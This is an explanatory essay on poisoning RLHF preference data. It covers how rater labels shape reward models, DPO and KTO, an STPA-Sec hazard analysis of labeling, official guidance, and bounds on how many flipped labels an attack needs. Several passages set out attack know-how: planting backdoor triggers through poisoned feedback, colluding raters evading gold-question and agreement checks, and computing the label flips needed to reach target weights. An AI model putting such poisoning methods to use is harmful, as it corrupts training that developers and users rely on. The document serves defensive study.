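# Human labeling and preference feedback as attack routes into model training

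## How human ratings steer the training of a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Developers first train the model to predict text from a very large collection of documents. This gives it knowledge and fluency, but no particular tendency to answer questions helpfully or refuse dangerous ones. The developers then show people two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and adjust the model to produce more answers like the ones people preferred.

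Raters are the people who judge a model's outputs. They include crowdworkers, contractors, paid experts, and users who press a thumbs-up button under a chatbot's reply. Raters don't directly edit the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), but each judgment used in training changes those numbers slightly. Raters therefore partly control the training process, and someone who controls enough of the judgments can steer the model in a direction the developer never wanted. How much one judgment changes the model depends on the steps between collecting it and producing the finished model.

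### From a click to a score

A rater might see two answers to a prompt about getting red wine out of a wool coat. One recommends blotting and cold water, and the other recommends bleach, which would ruin the coat. The rater chooses the first. The prompt, the two answers and the rater's choice form a preference pair.

The model that wrote those answers has usually already been trained on answers written by people. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the whole sequence for InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the labeling company Scale AI. The contractors wrote sample answers, and OpenAI trained the model to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts, a step known as supervised fine-tuning. Contractors then compared the model's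 own answers on about 33,000 prompts. To save time, each contractor ranked four to nine answers at once. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, so reversing one would add 36 wrong labels to the data.

Nobody can pay people to judge everything a model writes during training. OpenAI therefore trained a reward model, a second network that takes in a prompt and an answer and outputs one number, the score. The Bradley–Terry formula, a standard statistical model of comparisons, links scores to clicks:

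$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the answers, $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$, and the left side is the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$. If the cold-water answer scores 1 higher than the bleach answer, the formula gives $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or a 73% chance that a rater prefers it. A gap of 0 gives 50% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change it.

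Training the reward model means finding scores under which the clicks in the data are as probable as possible. The quantity to minimize, the loss, is

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

where $D$ is the set of preference pairs, $y_w$ is the answer the rater chose, $y_l$ is the one the rater rejected, $\phi$ stands for the reward model's parameters, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the data, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the same curve as in the Bradley–Terry formula.

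A little arithmetic with this loss shows what a wrong label does. Suppose the reward model already scores cold water 1 above bleach. An honest label widens the gap with a force of 0.27, which is one minus the probability the formula gave to that label. A flipped label narrows the gap with a force of 0.73. So a wrong label on a pair that the model already ranks correctly pushes almost three times as hard as a right one. Or suppose 100 raters see this pair and 73 choose cold water. The loss is lowest at a gap of 1. If ten of the 73 switch sides, the best gap drops to 0.53. (This treats the pair alone. A real reward model shares what it learns across similar pairs, so the effect of a label spreads.)

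The formula fits real data fairly well. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes the equivalent project at Anthropic. Its reward models for helpfulness predicted raters' choices correctly about as often as the score gaps implied. Models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness were correct slightly more often than the gaps implied.

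### From scores to behavior

In the last stage of the InstructGPT pipeline people drop out. OpenAI used about 31,000 prompts with no human labels at all. The language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method, shifts the language model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The goal is to maximize

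$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\left[r_\phi(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

In this expression, $D$ is the set of prompts, $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, gives to answer $y$ for prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model after supervised fine-tuning. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two models' probabilities differ and is zero when they match. The number $\beta$ sets how heavily that difference is penalized. Without the penalty, the model could learn to give strange answers that the reward model overrates because no rater ever judged anything like them. PPO also discourages large changes within a single step. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) explains that PPO clips each update,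 which removes the incentive to change an answer's probability by more than a set ratio.

The size of the penalty on drift, $\beta$, also determines how strongly raters' opinions affect the model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the exact solution for training with this penalty, in which each answer's starting probability is multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the answer's score, and then rescaled. A score gap of 1 between two answers therefore multiplies the odds between them by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 7 at $\beta = 0.5$ and about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$. Actual training runs only approximate this solution, but they shift the odds in the same direction, and a modest majority among raters can become near-certainty in the model.

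Still, a label affects the language model only indirectly. The label changes a score, the reward model extends that score to answers no rater saw, and the language model has to produce such an answer before PPO can reinforce it. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, simulated a rater who plants a secret trigger, and found the reward model much easier to corrupt than the finished language model. Reward scores can also become unreliable when the data is honest. Bai and colleagues split their data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimized a language model against one of them. The two reward models agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the one used in training gave higher scores than the independent one.

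### Training without a reward model

Rafailov and colleagues' own method, direct preference optimization (DPO), removes the middle step. They take the exact solution above and solve it for the score. The result is $s_\theta(x,y)$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone, where $s_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$. Since the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the gap between two scores, that extra term cancels, and the language model can serve as its own reward model:

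$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

The symbols have the same meanings as before, and $D$ is again the set of preference pairs. Each update raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The update is stronger when the model currently ranks the two answers in the opposite order from the label. If a rater chose the bleach answer, training raises the probability of that answer directly, with no separate reward model that could make the label's effect less precise.

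Both methods need pairs, and most users never give any. They press a thumb or they don't. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, built a method for single votes and named it after Kahneman and Tversky, the psychologists who observed that people judge gains and losses against a reference point. Its loss is the average of $\lambda_y - v(x,y)$, where

$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\, \sigma\big(\beta(r_\theta(x,y) - z_0)\big) & \text{for a thumbs-up} \\ \lambda_U\, \sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - r_\theta(x,y))\big) & \text{for a thumbs-down} \end{cases}$$

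Here $r_\theta(x,y) = \log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ measures how much more probable training has made the answer. The reference point $z_0$ is the model's overall drift from its starting point, in practice a rough estimate of the KL divergence, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the value levels off. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ apply to desirable and undesirable answers, and $\lambda_y$ is the one that matches the vote. KTO matched or beat DPO on models from 1 to 30 billion parameters, and it still did so on a 7-billion-parameter model after the experimenters discarded up to 90% of the positive examples.

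KTO and DPO treat a badly wrong label differently. Under DPO, a label pushes the model harder the more strongly it contradicts the model's current ordering, up to a maximum. Under KTO, the push fades toward zero when an answer's score is far from the reference point in either direction. Ethayarajh and colleagues see this as protection against mislabeled data, but concede that it may also discard correct labels that are hard to learn. It looks like at best a partial defense against deliberately dishonest votes, because the push is largest near the reference point, where a dishonest vote counts as much as an honest one.

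### Who does the rating

In early work at Anthropic, Bai and colleagues invited US workers with a "master" qualification on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and later added people from Upwork. They noticed that roughly 20 workers produced about 80% of the data, an average of 4% of the dataset each. One malicious rater in that group could have poisoned a few percent of the dataset alone.

Laboratories now mostly recruit raters through intermediaries. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers gather human ratings, quotes Anthropic's statement for Claude 3 that several "data work platforms" engage and manage its workers, and finds a similar statement for Claude 4. According to a clause in the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, the safety document released with the model, platform workers do preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. The policy-tracking site ConductAtlas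 reproduces the clause. The card for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic published in July 2026, also has a section on crowd workers.

Some newer projects require annotators to have credentials. For *ProfBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional tasks, a vendor recruited people with a PhD, an MBA or equivalent experience, and they had to pass a test first. Each spent 10 to 20 hours on a task and wrote 15 to 60 criteria for scoring answers to it. Reviewers marked 41.4% of the criteria as needing improvement at some stage. ProfBench is for testing models, but the same kind of rubric can guide training. In that case, whoever writes a criterion influences the score of every answer graded with it.

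Users are the cheapest raters and the hardest to supervise. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) discusses ChatGPT's comparison mode, which occasionally shows users two replies and asks them to choose one. Users know better than any contractor what they meant by their question. But because users decide what to ask, the company cannot easily slip in gold questions (items with a known answer) or ask for the same judgment twice.

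AI systems now do part of the labeling. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues were already describing work in which a language model produces the preference labels for a trait such as harmlessness and people contribute only a written rubric. One reason to use a model is that it can agree with the average human rating more closely than individual workers do. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a study of evaluation rather than training, 468 crowdworkers scored 900 chatbot responses. OpenAI's o3 model agreed with the average human score at 0.583 on a coefficient where 1 is perfect agreement, while individual workers agreed with the average of the other workers at only 0.320. It is harder to say how far the shift has gone inside the laboratories. Anthropic's clause for Opus 4.8 lists what human workers do but gives no quantities, so an outsider cannot tell from it whether people supply most of the comparisons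 or a small share.

### How often honest raters disagree

Two raters choosing at random would agree on about half of all pairs. Careful raters agree more often, but less than one might hope. Ouyang and colleagues report that the contractors who produced their training data agreed 72.6% of the time. A second group, which OpenAI hired from the same vendors without the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), on an earlier project, reports 72% agreement for its labelers. The researchers on that project agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and about 80% on the easiest, and reached about 95% after discussing the comparisons. Some of that increase must come from people deferring to each other, but it suggests that much of the disagreement arises because one rater notices something another missed.

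Bai and colleagues found only about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers, which they called poor. This figure is not directly comparable with OpenAI's because it does not measure agreement among the workers themselves. It also comes from about 320 examples, which the researchers suspected were an unlucky sample. The wording of the question also affects agreement. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 69.00% of the time on which answer was more helpful and 66.53% on which was safer, but only 61.65% when asked for one overall preference.

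Agreement of 73% means that each rater unintentionally gets about 16% of the labels wrong. This is a rough estimate, which assumes that every pair has one right answer and that each rater misses it independently at the same rate.

### Kinds of rater and levels of access

A label that looks wrong may come from a *careless rater*, who puts in too little effort and has no aim, or from a *malicious rater*, who picks wrong labels in order to change the language model. Cai and Li model the careless rater by setting the probability of choosing answer A to $1/2 + \eta\,(p - 1/2)$, where $p$ is the share of the population that prefers A and $\eta$ is the rater's attentiveness. At $\eta = 1$ the rater chooses as the population does, and at $\eta = 0$ the rater chooses at random. The formula doesn't cover malicious raters, because someone who reliably chose the worse answer would need a negative $\eta$,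 which Cai and Li don't allow.

An *honest dissenter* reads carefully and sincerely disagrees with the majority. Whether the disagreement counts as an error depends on what the developer wants the labels for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) interprets the Anthropic project as treating labels as evidence, because the researchers let workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant and chose workers for the quality of their conversations rather than for agreement. On that view, the dissenter may be the most informative worker, and filtering by agreement would discard that information.

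A *strategic rater* has sincere preferences but exaggerates them. Somebody who mildly likes short answers might vote for the shorter one every time, even when the longer one seems better. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) distinguish this person from an adversary who corrupts data at will. They prove that a single strategic rater among $k$ can make an existing method's result almost arbitrarily bad. In their example, the rater shifts the whole policy by overstating a preference about a feature that nobody, including the rater, cares about. This is a worst-case result for a model in which scores are a weighted sum of known features. However, any method that gives raters no reason to misreport can, in the worst case, achieve only $1/k$ of the best possible average satisfaction.

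These people's influence depends on how much of the example they supply. A rater who only votes approves or rejects an answer that the model wrote. A rater who only labels is given fixed pairs and says which answer is better, so the most an attacker can do in that role is flip labels. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) point out in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* that this confines the attacker to the comparisons already in the dataset.

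An attacker has more options when they control both the prompts and the labels. At Anthropic, the same person wrote the prompt and ranked both answers. Rando and Tramèr remark that giving the two jobs to different people could make the data more robust, and that Anthropic did not explore this because the simpler setup worked well. At OpenAI the jobs were largely separate. Customers wrote most of the InstructGPT prompts, with a limit of 200 per customer, and contractors ranked the answers. An ordinary chatbot user falls somewhere in between, because they can only vote on answers but can ask whatever they like, which matters if the company trains on the conversation.

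An attacker has the most access when they can supply the whole pair: the prompt, both answers and the label. This is data injection, and a vendor that delivers finished examples could do it. The answers then don't have to resemble anything the model would have written.

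## Hazard analysis of the labeling process, with the rater as a controller

A user who presses a thumbs-up button has far less access than a vendor that delivers finished examples, but both submit judgments that end up changing the model's parameters. Safety engineers use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to analyze systems like this, in which people and machines steer something through a series of commands. They have applied it to aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices. *Systems thinking for safety and security* (Young and Leveson, 2013) adapted it to security under the name STPA-Sec.

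Young and Leveson begin with the losses to prevent and the system states that would let an attacker cause them, whereas security teams often begin with who might attack and by what route. Young and Leveson's approach suits labeling because a developer usually knows much more about its own training pipeline than about its raters' intentions.

The method, described in Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018), treats safety as a control problem, whereas traditional analysis looks for a chain of failures in which one broken part or human error causes the next. In the handbook's view, accidents happen when nothing enforces the limits on how the system may behave, which can happen even when every part works as designed. In RLHF, a rater can follow the guidelines exactly and still teach the model something harmful if the guidelines are bad.

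An analyst works in four steps: define the losses and hazards, draw the control structure, list the unsafe control actions, and identify the scenarios that could cause them. The security version adds deliberate actions only in the last step. The application to labeling below is a worked example, and its hazards and table of unsafe control actions do not come from a published analysis.

### Losses and hazards

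In the handbook's definition, a loss involves something stakeholders value, such as life, property, reputation or the purpose of the system. For a chatbot, the losses might include injury to a person, failure to give users the help they came for, and loss of public trust in the developer.

A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. Leveson and Thomas illustrate this with a nuclear power plant. Its engineers can't control the wind, and perhaps not the location of the nearest city, but they can control whether the plant releases radioactive material. The release is therefore the hazard. Similarly, a developer can't control who asks a chatbot for help with a poison, but it can influence whether the chatbot provides it. Three hazards cover most of what wrong labels could cause:

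- **H-1:** The language model helps with requests that the developer's policy forbids.
- **H-2:** The language model refuses, or handles badly, requests that it should help with.
- **H-3:** The language model gives false or slanted answers as if they were sound.

A malicious rater doesn't belong on this list. Leveson and Thomas warn against naming components or causes at this stage, because analysts who do so tend to overlook other causes later. Someone who listed "malicious rater" might never consider confusing guidelines or a faulty database.

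Each hazard can be turned into a constraint. The simplest constraint reverses the hazard, so H-1 becomes a requirement that the model refuse forbidden requests. Leveson and Thomas also recommend constraints for cases where the hazard occurs anyway. For labeling, for example, the developer must be able to detect that a model has learned from wrong labels and undo the damage.

### Who controls what

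Thomas's *STPA intro* describes a basic control loop in which a controller issues control actions to affect a controlled process and receives feedback about the state of that process. The controller's beliefs about the process are its process model, and its control algorithm is how it chooses an action given those beliefs. A pilot who shoots down a friendly aircraft has usually mistaken it for an enemy. This error in the pilot's process model leads to the same command whether the identification signal failed by accident or somebody faked it.

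In labeling, the developer is at the top of the structure. It writes the guidelines, chooses prompts and pays the vendor. The vendor recruits raters, assigns their work and can remove them. Raters send their labels to a database called the label store. The labels then affect the language model, either through a reward model or directly with DPO.

Feedback travels upward through the same structure. Raters see the model's answers, the vendor sees the raters' work, and the developer sees test results for the finished model. The rater's feedback is especially poor, because a contractor working through a fixed batch sees the next pair but never learns how the previous label affected the model.

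Drawing the rater as a controller prompts the analyst to ask what the rater believes and wants. It also fits how labels work in practice, since training software acts on thousands of them without anyone approving each one. An engineer could reasonably draw the rater as a sensor that measures answer quality and reports it to the developer, and people who call wrong labels "noise" have roughly this picture in mind. But sensors have no aims, so an analyst who draws the rater as one will mostly look for accidental errors.

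### The rater's unsafe control actions

An unsafe control action is a command that leads to a hazard in a particular context. *Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) gives the example of a computer that issues a shift-to-park command while the vehicle is moving, though the same command is harmless when the vehicle is stationary. Similarly, a label that favors a refusal is correct when the prompt asks how to make a nerve agent but wrong when it asks how to boil an egg.

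Analysts look for four types of unsafe control action. The controller can fail to give a necessary command, give a command it shouldn't, give a command at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stop a command too soon or continue it too long. A single click has no duration, so in the table, the fourth type covers a rater's series of labels on one kind of request, taken as one continuing command.

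| Type | Unsafe control action | Possible reason of a careless rater | Possible reason of a malicious rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not given | The rater skips a pair in which one answer gives forbidden help, so no label discourages that answer (H-1) | The answers are long and skipping is easy | The rater wants the model to keep giving such help |
| Wrongly given | The rater prefers an answer with forbidden help to a refusal (H-1) | The rater picks the longer answer without reading either | The rater wants the model to comply |
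| Wrong time or order | The rater corrects a label on a false answer after the developer has already trained on it (H-3) | The rater puts off checking earlier work | The rater wants the false answer to influence training |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The rater keeps favoring refusals after the model has started refusing harmless requests (H-2) | The rater applies an old rule out of habit | The rater wants the model to be useless on that subject |

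The table covers a rater who only labels. A rater who also writes prompts, as Anthropic's early crowdworkers did, has a second control action, and an analyst would have to go through all four types again for that action.

### The same label for different reasons

In every row of the table, the careless rater and the malicious rater issue the same unsafe control action, and only the scenario that explains it differs. Suppose a rater prefers the answer that recommends bleach for the wine-stained wool coat. The rater may not have read the answers, may have misunderstood the task, or may want the model to give destructive advice. The label store receives the same entry in each case, and the training loss has no term for motive, so the wrong label has the same effect on training whatever the reason.

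A quality check of this entry can reveal that the label is wrong, but not why. The rater may not be at fault. Leveson and Thomas's scenarios include safe commands that the rest of the system fails to carry out. Here, the rater may have chosen cold water, and then a bug in the interface swapped the two answers or an employee with database access reversed the label.

Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham (2026) point out in *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* that accidents and attacks arise from the same design flaws, so fixing a flaw may prevent both. For example, if three people label every pair and the majority decides, two honest raters outvote one bad label, and no one has to find out whether the third rater chose it by mistake or on purpose.

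Motive still matters when a rater gives many labels. Random clicks on 1,000 pairs about one subject produce about 500 correct labels and 500 wrong ones, which pulls the score gap between good and bad answers toward zero and weakens what the model learns. A malicious rater who reverses all 1,000 labels pulls the model toward the opposite preference. A quality team can look for this difference, but it doesn't prove intent, because a careless rater may always choose the longer answer and a malicious rater may scatter wrong labels to look careless.

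### Quality control as a second loop

The people who check raters' work run a second control loop. The rater is the controller in the first loop and part of the controlled process in the second.

| | Labeling loop | Quality-control loop |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | Rater | Quality team at the vendor or developer |
| Controlled process | Language model, through the label store and training | Raters and their work |
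| Control actions | Labels | Paying, retraining, reweighting or removing raters |
| Feedback | Further answers to compare | Results on gold questions and agreement with other raters |
| Process model | What the guidelines require and which answer is better | How reliable each rater is |

The quality team has to infer rater reliability from gold questions and agreement checks, and a malicious rater can distort the results of both.

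A gold question tests only the kind of judgment it requires. Suppose a quality team scatters 50 gold questions at random among 1,000 pairs, and a rater reverses 20 labels on one subject. On average, only one of those 20 will fall on a gold question, and one miss in 50 looks like excellent work. If no gold question covers that subject, the rater will miss none. Raters can also learn to recognize gold questions, or identify them to each other.

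Agreement checks depend on the other raters being independent and mostly right. If several malicious raters vote together on the same items, they raise each other's agreement scores. An honest rater who disagrees with them then looks unreliable, and the quality team may remove that rater instead. As in the friendly-fire error, faked feedback leads a well-meaning controller to act against its own side. An honest rater who disagrees with the majority can also be removed when there is no attacker.

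The team's belief can be wrong even when both sensors work. A single reliability score averages over all of a rater's labels, so many good labels about recipes can make bad labels about medicine look reliable. The score is also tied to an account, which a different person may have started using.

The four types of unsafe control action apply to the quality team too. It can fail to remove a harmful rater, remove an honest one, act only after the model has been trained, or stop checking once a trial period ends. The reasons may also be innocent or corrupt. For example, a vendor that is paid for every accepted label has some incentive to check labels less carefully.

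### Labels that outlast the rater

Suppose a rater finishes a batch of labels in March. The developer trains a reward model on the batch in April, uses that reward model to train a language model in May, and releases the language model in June. If the quality team becomes suspicious in July and removes the rater, this protects future batches but doesn't change the released model. Deleting the rater's labels doesn't change it either, because training has already altered its parameters. To correct the behavior, the developer has to retrain the model or train it further.

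The delay also weakens the incentives the quality team uses to influence raters. A careless rater generally wants more paid work, so the threat of removal gives them a reason to improve. A malicious rater whose labels are already in the store may not care about being removed. Pay and removal therefore work better against carelessness than against sabotage.

Test results for the finished model rarely help the developer find the person responsible, because the reward model combines thousands of people's judgments into one score that doesn't show whose labels raised it. Ordinary tests may also miss behavior that appears only after a secret trigger. *Cybersecurity Management of AI Systems* (Shukla, Parada and Pearlson, 2021) reports a similar difficulty, based on 20 interviews at 15 organizations, mostly with managers, developers or security specialists. The interviewees found it hard to tell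 a surprising but valid output from the output of a compromised system, because people use machine learning partly to find answers they didn't expect.

Checks are therefore most useful before training. A developer can hold each batch until the quality team has examined it. The developer can also record which account supplied each label and keep that record after the rater leaves. Otherwise, a developer who later identifies a malicious rater may not know which labels to remove before retraining.

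### What the method can and cannot establish

Analysts have applied STPA-Sec to other parts of AI. Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, use it to plan the defense of an AI data center against a hostile state. Parada's MIT thesis, *A Systems Theory Approach to Cybersecuring a Supervised Machine Learning System* (2023), is closer to labeling. Parada argues that models with millions or billions of parameters are too opaque to secure by studying the model alone, and that a security team should examine how the parts of the whole system interact. The thesis makes general recommendations and covers only supervised learning, in which a model learns from labeled examples. This includes training a reward model on preference pairs, but not the PPO stage that follows.

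The best evidence on how well the method works for AI security comes from a wargame that Walsh and colleagues ran at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. The imagined system was a swarm of AI-guided surveillance drones supervised by one person. The defenders used STPA-Sec to anticipate attacks and choose countermeasures. The attackers, who had incomplete knowledge of the system, used a modified version of the method and came up with 21 attacks, 20 of which were relevant. The defenders had not anticipated 11 of them, and 10 succeeded at least partly.

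The defenders identified most of the hazards on the attackers' list, but missed the possibility of a drone becoming uncontrollable. Their plans stopped intruders disguised as friendly forces, because friendly forces carried identification tags, but did not counter decoys that drew a drone away from the real threat. The percentages come from a single exercise with an imagined system, so they don't carry over to labeling. Still, trained analysts missed half the attacks on a system they had drawn themselves, so the table of rater actions above is probably incomplete too.

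In the wargame, the attackers proposed printed patterns that make an image-recognition model overlook a person, and the defenders considered training their model to resist them. Walsh and colleagues concluded that only practical testing could determine who would win. Wrong labels raise the same difficulty. The table shows that a rater could prefer an answer that gives forbidden help, but it does not show whether one such label in a thousand would noticeably change the model.

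The method also doesn't estimate how likely an attack is. *Technique for Managing STPA Results in Physical Security Applications* (Sandt and Williams, 2022) lists among the method's limitations that it produces a great deal of output and doesn't prioritize it. A developer with a long list of unsafe control actions still needs experiments to learn which ones do damage, and evidence from real labeling operations to learn which ones occur.

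### Official guidance on labels

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gives specific advice about labelers in *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022). It warns that whoever creates and labels the data directly influences the model's behavior, and that wrong labels may be either innocent or deliberate. Its recommendations address different parts of the two loops:

- **Training and written guidance** for labelers reduce unintentional mistakes. They do nothing to stop someone who understands the task and chooses the wrong answer on purpose.
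- **Vetting**, in proportion to the harm that wrong labels could cause, is aimed at deliberate attacks by insiders. It is hard to apply to chatbot users.
- **Several labelers for each item**, with an alert when they differ, can expose a wrong label whatever the reason for it. In preference data, many of those alerts would come from honest disagreement.
- **Random audits** of purchased datasets estimate how many labels are wrong. A small number of malicious labels can disappear among the honest errors.
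- **Limits on any one labeler's share** of the dataset reduce the damage that one person can do, and nobody has to judge that person's intent first.

The last recommendation fits the hazard analysis best, and the NCSC suggests it for cases where vetting isn't feasible. Such a limit would have been hard to apply to Anthropic's early data collection, which depended heavily on a few prolific workers. A cap of 1% per person requires at least 100 raters, and the vendor has to know that each account belongs to a different person.

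The NCSC is wary of software techniques that search a finished dataset for poisoned examples. Researchers have tested most of them only in academic settings, so the NCSC suggests them as a last resort for developers who have to use data they don't trust.

Other agencies treat labels as part of a wider problem of data security. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) includes training data among the supply-chain components that an attacker could exploit. NCSC New Zealand's *Joint Guidance* introduces guidance on AI data that the agency wrote with the US National Security Agency and other partners. According to Cyber Exchange's summary, *National Cyber Security Centre: AI Data Security*, the guidance recommends that organizations verify third-party data when it arrives and consider cryptographic signatures. A signature can show that nobody has altered a label since it was signed. This guards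 against tampering in the label store but not against a malicious rater, whose label would carry a valid signature.

The NCSC excluded reinforcement learning from its 2022 principles because developers build such systems differently. Its updated *Machine learning principles* still don't specifically cover reinforcement learning, and the agency says additional precautions are likely to be necessary. A developer using RLHF can apply the advice on labelers to the data for its reward model, but gets no specific advice about the PPO stage, where the language model learns to exploit whatever the reward model has learned.

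## What theory says a given number of flipped labels can do

Learning theory explains why the number of wrong labels needed to change a model depends heavily on whether the errors are random or chosen by an attacker.

### Random errors and chosen errors

Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning from Noisy Examples*, studied a learner that tries to find the rule behind a set of labeled examples when each label independently has the same chance $q$ of being wrong. They proved that the learner can still find a nearly correct rule if $q$ is below one half and there are enough examples.

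Random errors affect all candidate rules about equally, so the true rule still fits the labels best. The true rule disagrees with a share $q$ of the labels, while a rule that is wrong on a share $\epsilon$ of the examples disagrees with $q + \epsilon(1-2q)$. At 30% noise, these shares are 30% for the true rule and 34% for a rule with 10% error, a difference that can be detected in a large sample. The number of examples needed grows with $1/(1-2q)^2$, which is about 6 at 30% noise and 100 at 45%.

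Kearns and Li (1993), in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, studied errors chosen by an adversary rather than by chance. The adversary controls a random share of the examples, knows the true rule, and can replace those examples with anything. If that share reaches $\epsilon/(1+\epsilon)$, no learner can guarantee an error below $\epsilon$. For a target error of 10%, the limit is about 9% of the examples, and more data doesn't raise it.

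Suppose two rules agree on everything except questions about bleach, which make up 10% of honest examples. An adversary controls 91 of 1,000 training examples, and about 91 of the 909 honest ones are about bleach. The adversary turns all of its examples into questions about bleach with the wrong answer. The learner then has equal evidence for both rules, and if it chooses the wrong one, it will be wrong on 10% of honest examples. The same tie would occur with a million examples if the adversary controlled the same share of them.

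This adversary can write new examples, which is closer to data injection than to label flipping. The power of an attacker who can only flip labels depends heavily on who picks the items. Someone who can flip any label in the dataset can create the tie with 50 flips, by reversing half of the 100 honest labels about bleach. But a rater who receives a random 9% of the items will see only about nine of those 100, and reversing them all leaves about 91 correct labels. If items are assigned at random, attackers would need to supply half of all the labels to create the tie.

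Disagreement among honest raters shrinks that margin. If 73% of them prefer cold water to bleach for the wine-stained wool coat, attackers who always vote for bleach win the majority once they supply about 32% of the labels.

Researchers first built label-flip attacks against support vector machines, classifiers that separate two classes of examples with the widest possible margin. In *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2011) compared random flips with deliberately chosen ones. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert (2012) searched for the flips that would cause the most classification errors in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*. In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) point out that preference data poses a different problem because each label compares two answers instead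 of assigning one example to a class.

### What one flip does under DPO

Yang and colleagues analyze flips under DPO, which trains the language model directly on preference pairs. They assume a log-linear policy. Such a policy describes each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ by a fixed list of numbers, its features $\psi(x,y)$, and training adjusts only the weight on each feature:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \frac{e^{\psi(x,y)\cdot\theta}}{\sum_{y'} e^{\psi(x,y')\cdot\theta}}$$

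The features might come from a language model whose own parameters stay frozen.

Training follows the gradient of the loss (its slope with respect to each weight) and settles where the gradient is zero. Let $v = \psi(x,y_w) - \psi(x,y_l)$ be the difference between the features of the chosen and rejected answers. The theorem is that flipping the label adds $\beta v$ to the gradient, whatever the weights are.

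To prove this, let $z = \beta\, v\cdot(\theta - \theta_{\mathrm{ref}})$, where $\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ denotes the reference policy's weights. The pair contributes $-\beta\,\sigma(-z)\,v$ to the gradient with its original label and $+\beta\,\sigma(z)\,v$ with the flipped one. Since $\sigma(z)+\sigma(-z)=1$, flipping the label changes the gradient by $\beta v$. The same holds for the reward model in the wool-coat example, where the forces of the honest and flipped labels, 0.27 and 0.73, add up to 1, as they would at any gap.

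Because the shift is fixed, an attacker can calculate it before training begins. The attacker picks target weights $\theta^\dagger$ and computes $g^\dagger$, the gradient of the loss on the original labels at that point. This is the pull of the honest data away from the target. Training on the attacked data settles exactly at the target if the flipped pairs, the set $F$, cancel that pull:

$$g^\dagger + \sum_{i\in F} \beta v_i = 0$$

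If the flipped labels cancel most of the loss gradient at the target weights, the trained weights end up near the target. The remaining distance is at most the size of the leftover gradient divided by a constant that measures how sharply the loss curves.

### How many flips an attack needs

Yang and colleagues scale the features so that no answer's list is longer than 1. The difference between two answers is then at most 2 long, and a flip shifts the gradient by at most $2\beta$. This gives a lower bound on the number of flips:

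$$|F| \ge \frac{\lVert g^\dagger\rVert}{2\beta}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$ and a pull of length 10, the attacker needs at least 50 flips.

The size of the dataset doesn't appear in the formula, but it affects the pull. The loss here is a sum over pairs, not an average, so ten times as many pairs of the same kind would pull about ten times as hard and raise the minimum number of flips to about 500. The bound therefore behaves more like a percentage of the dataset than a fixed number. A smaller $\beta$ in the denominator weakens each flip, but it weakens the pull of each honest pair by the same factor, so it doesn't make the model proportionally harder to attack.

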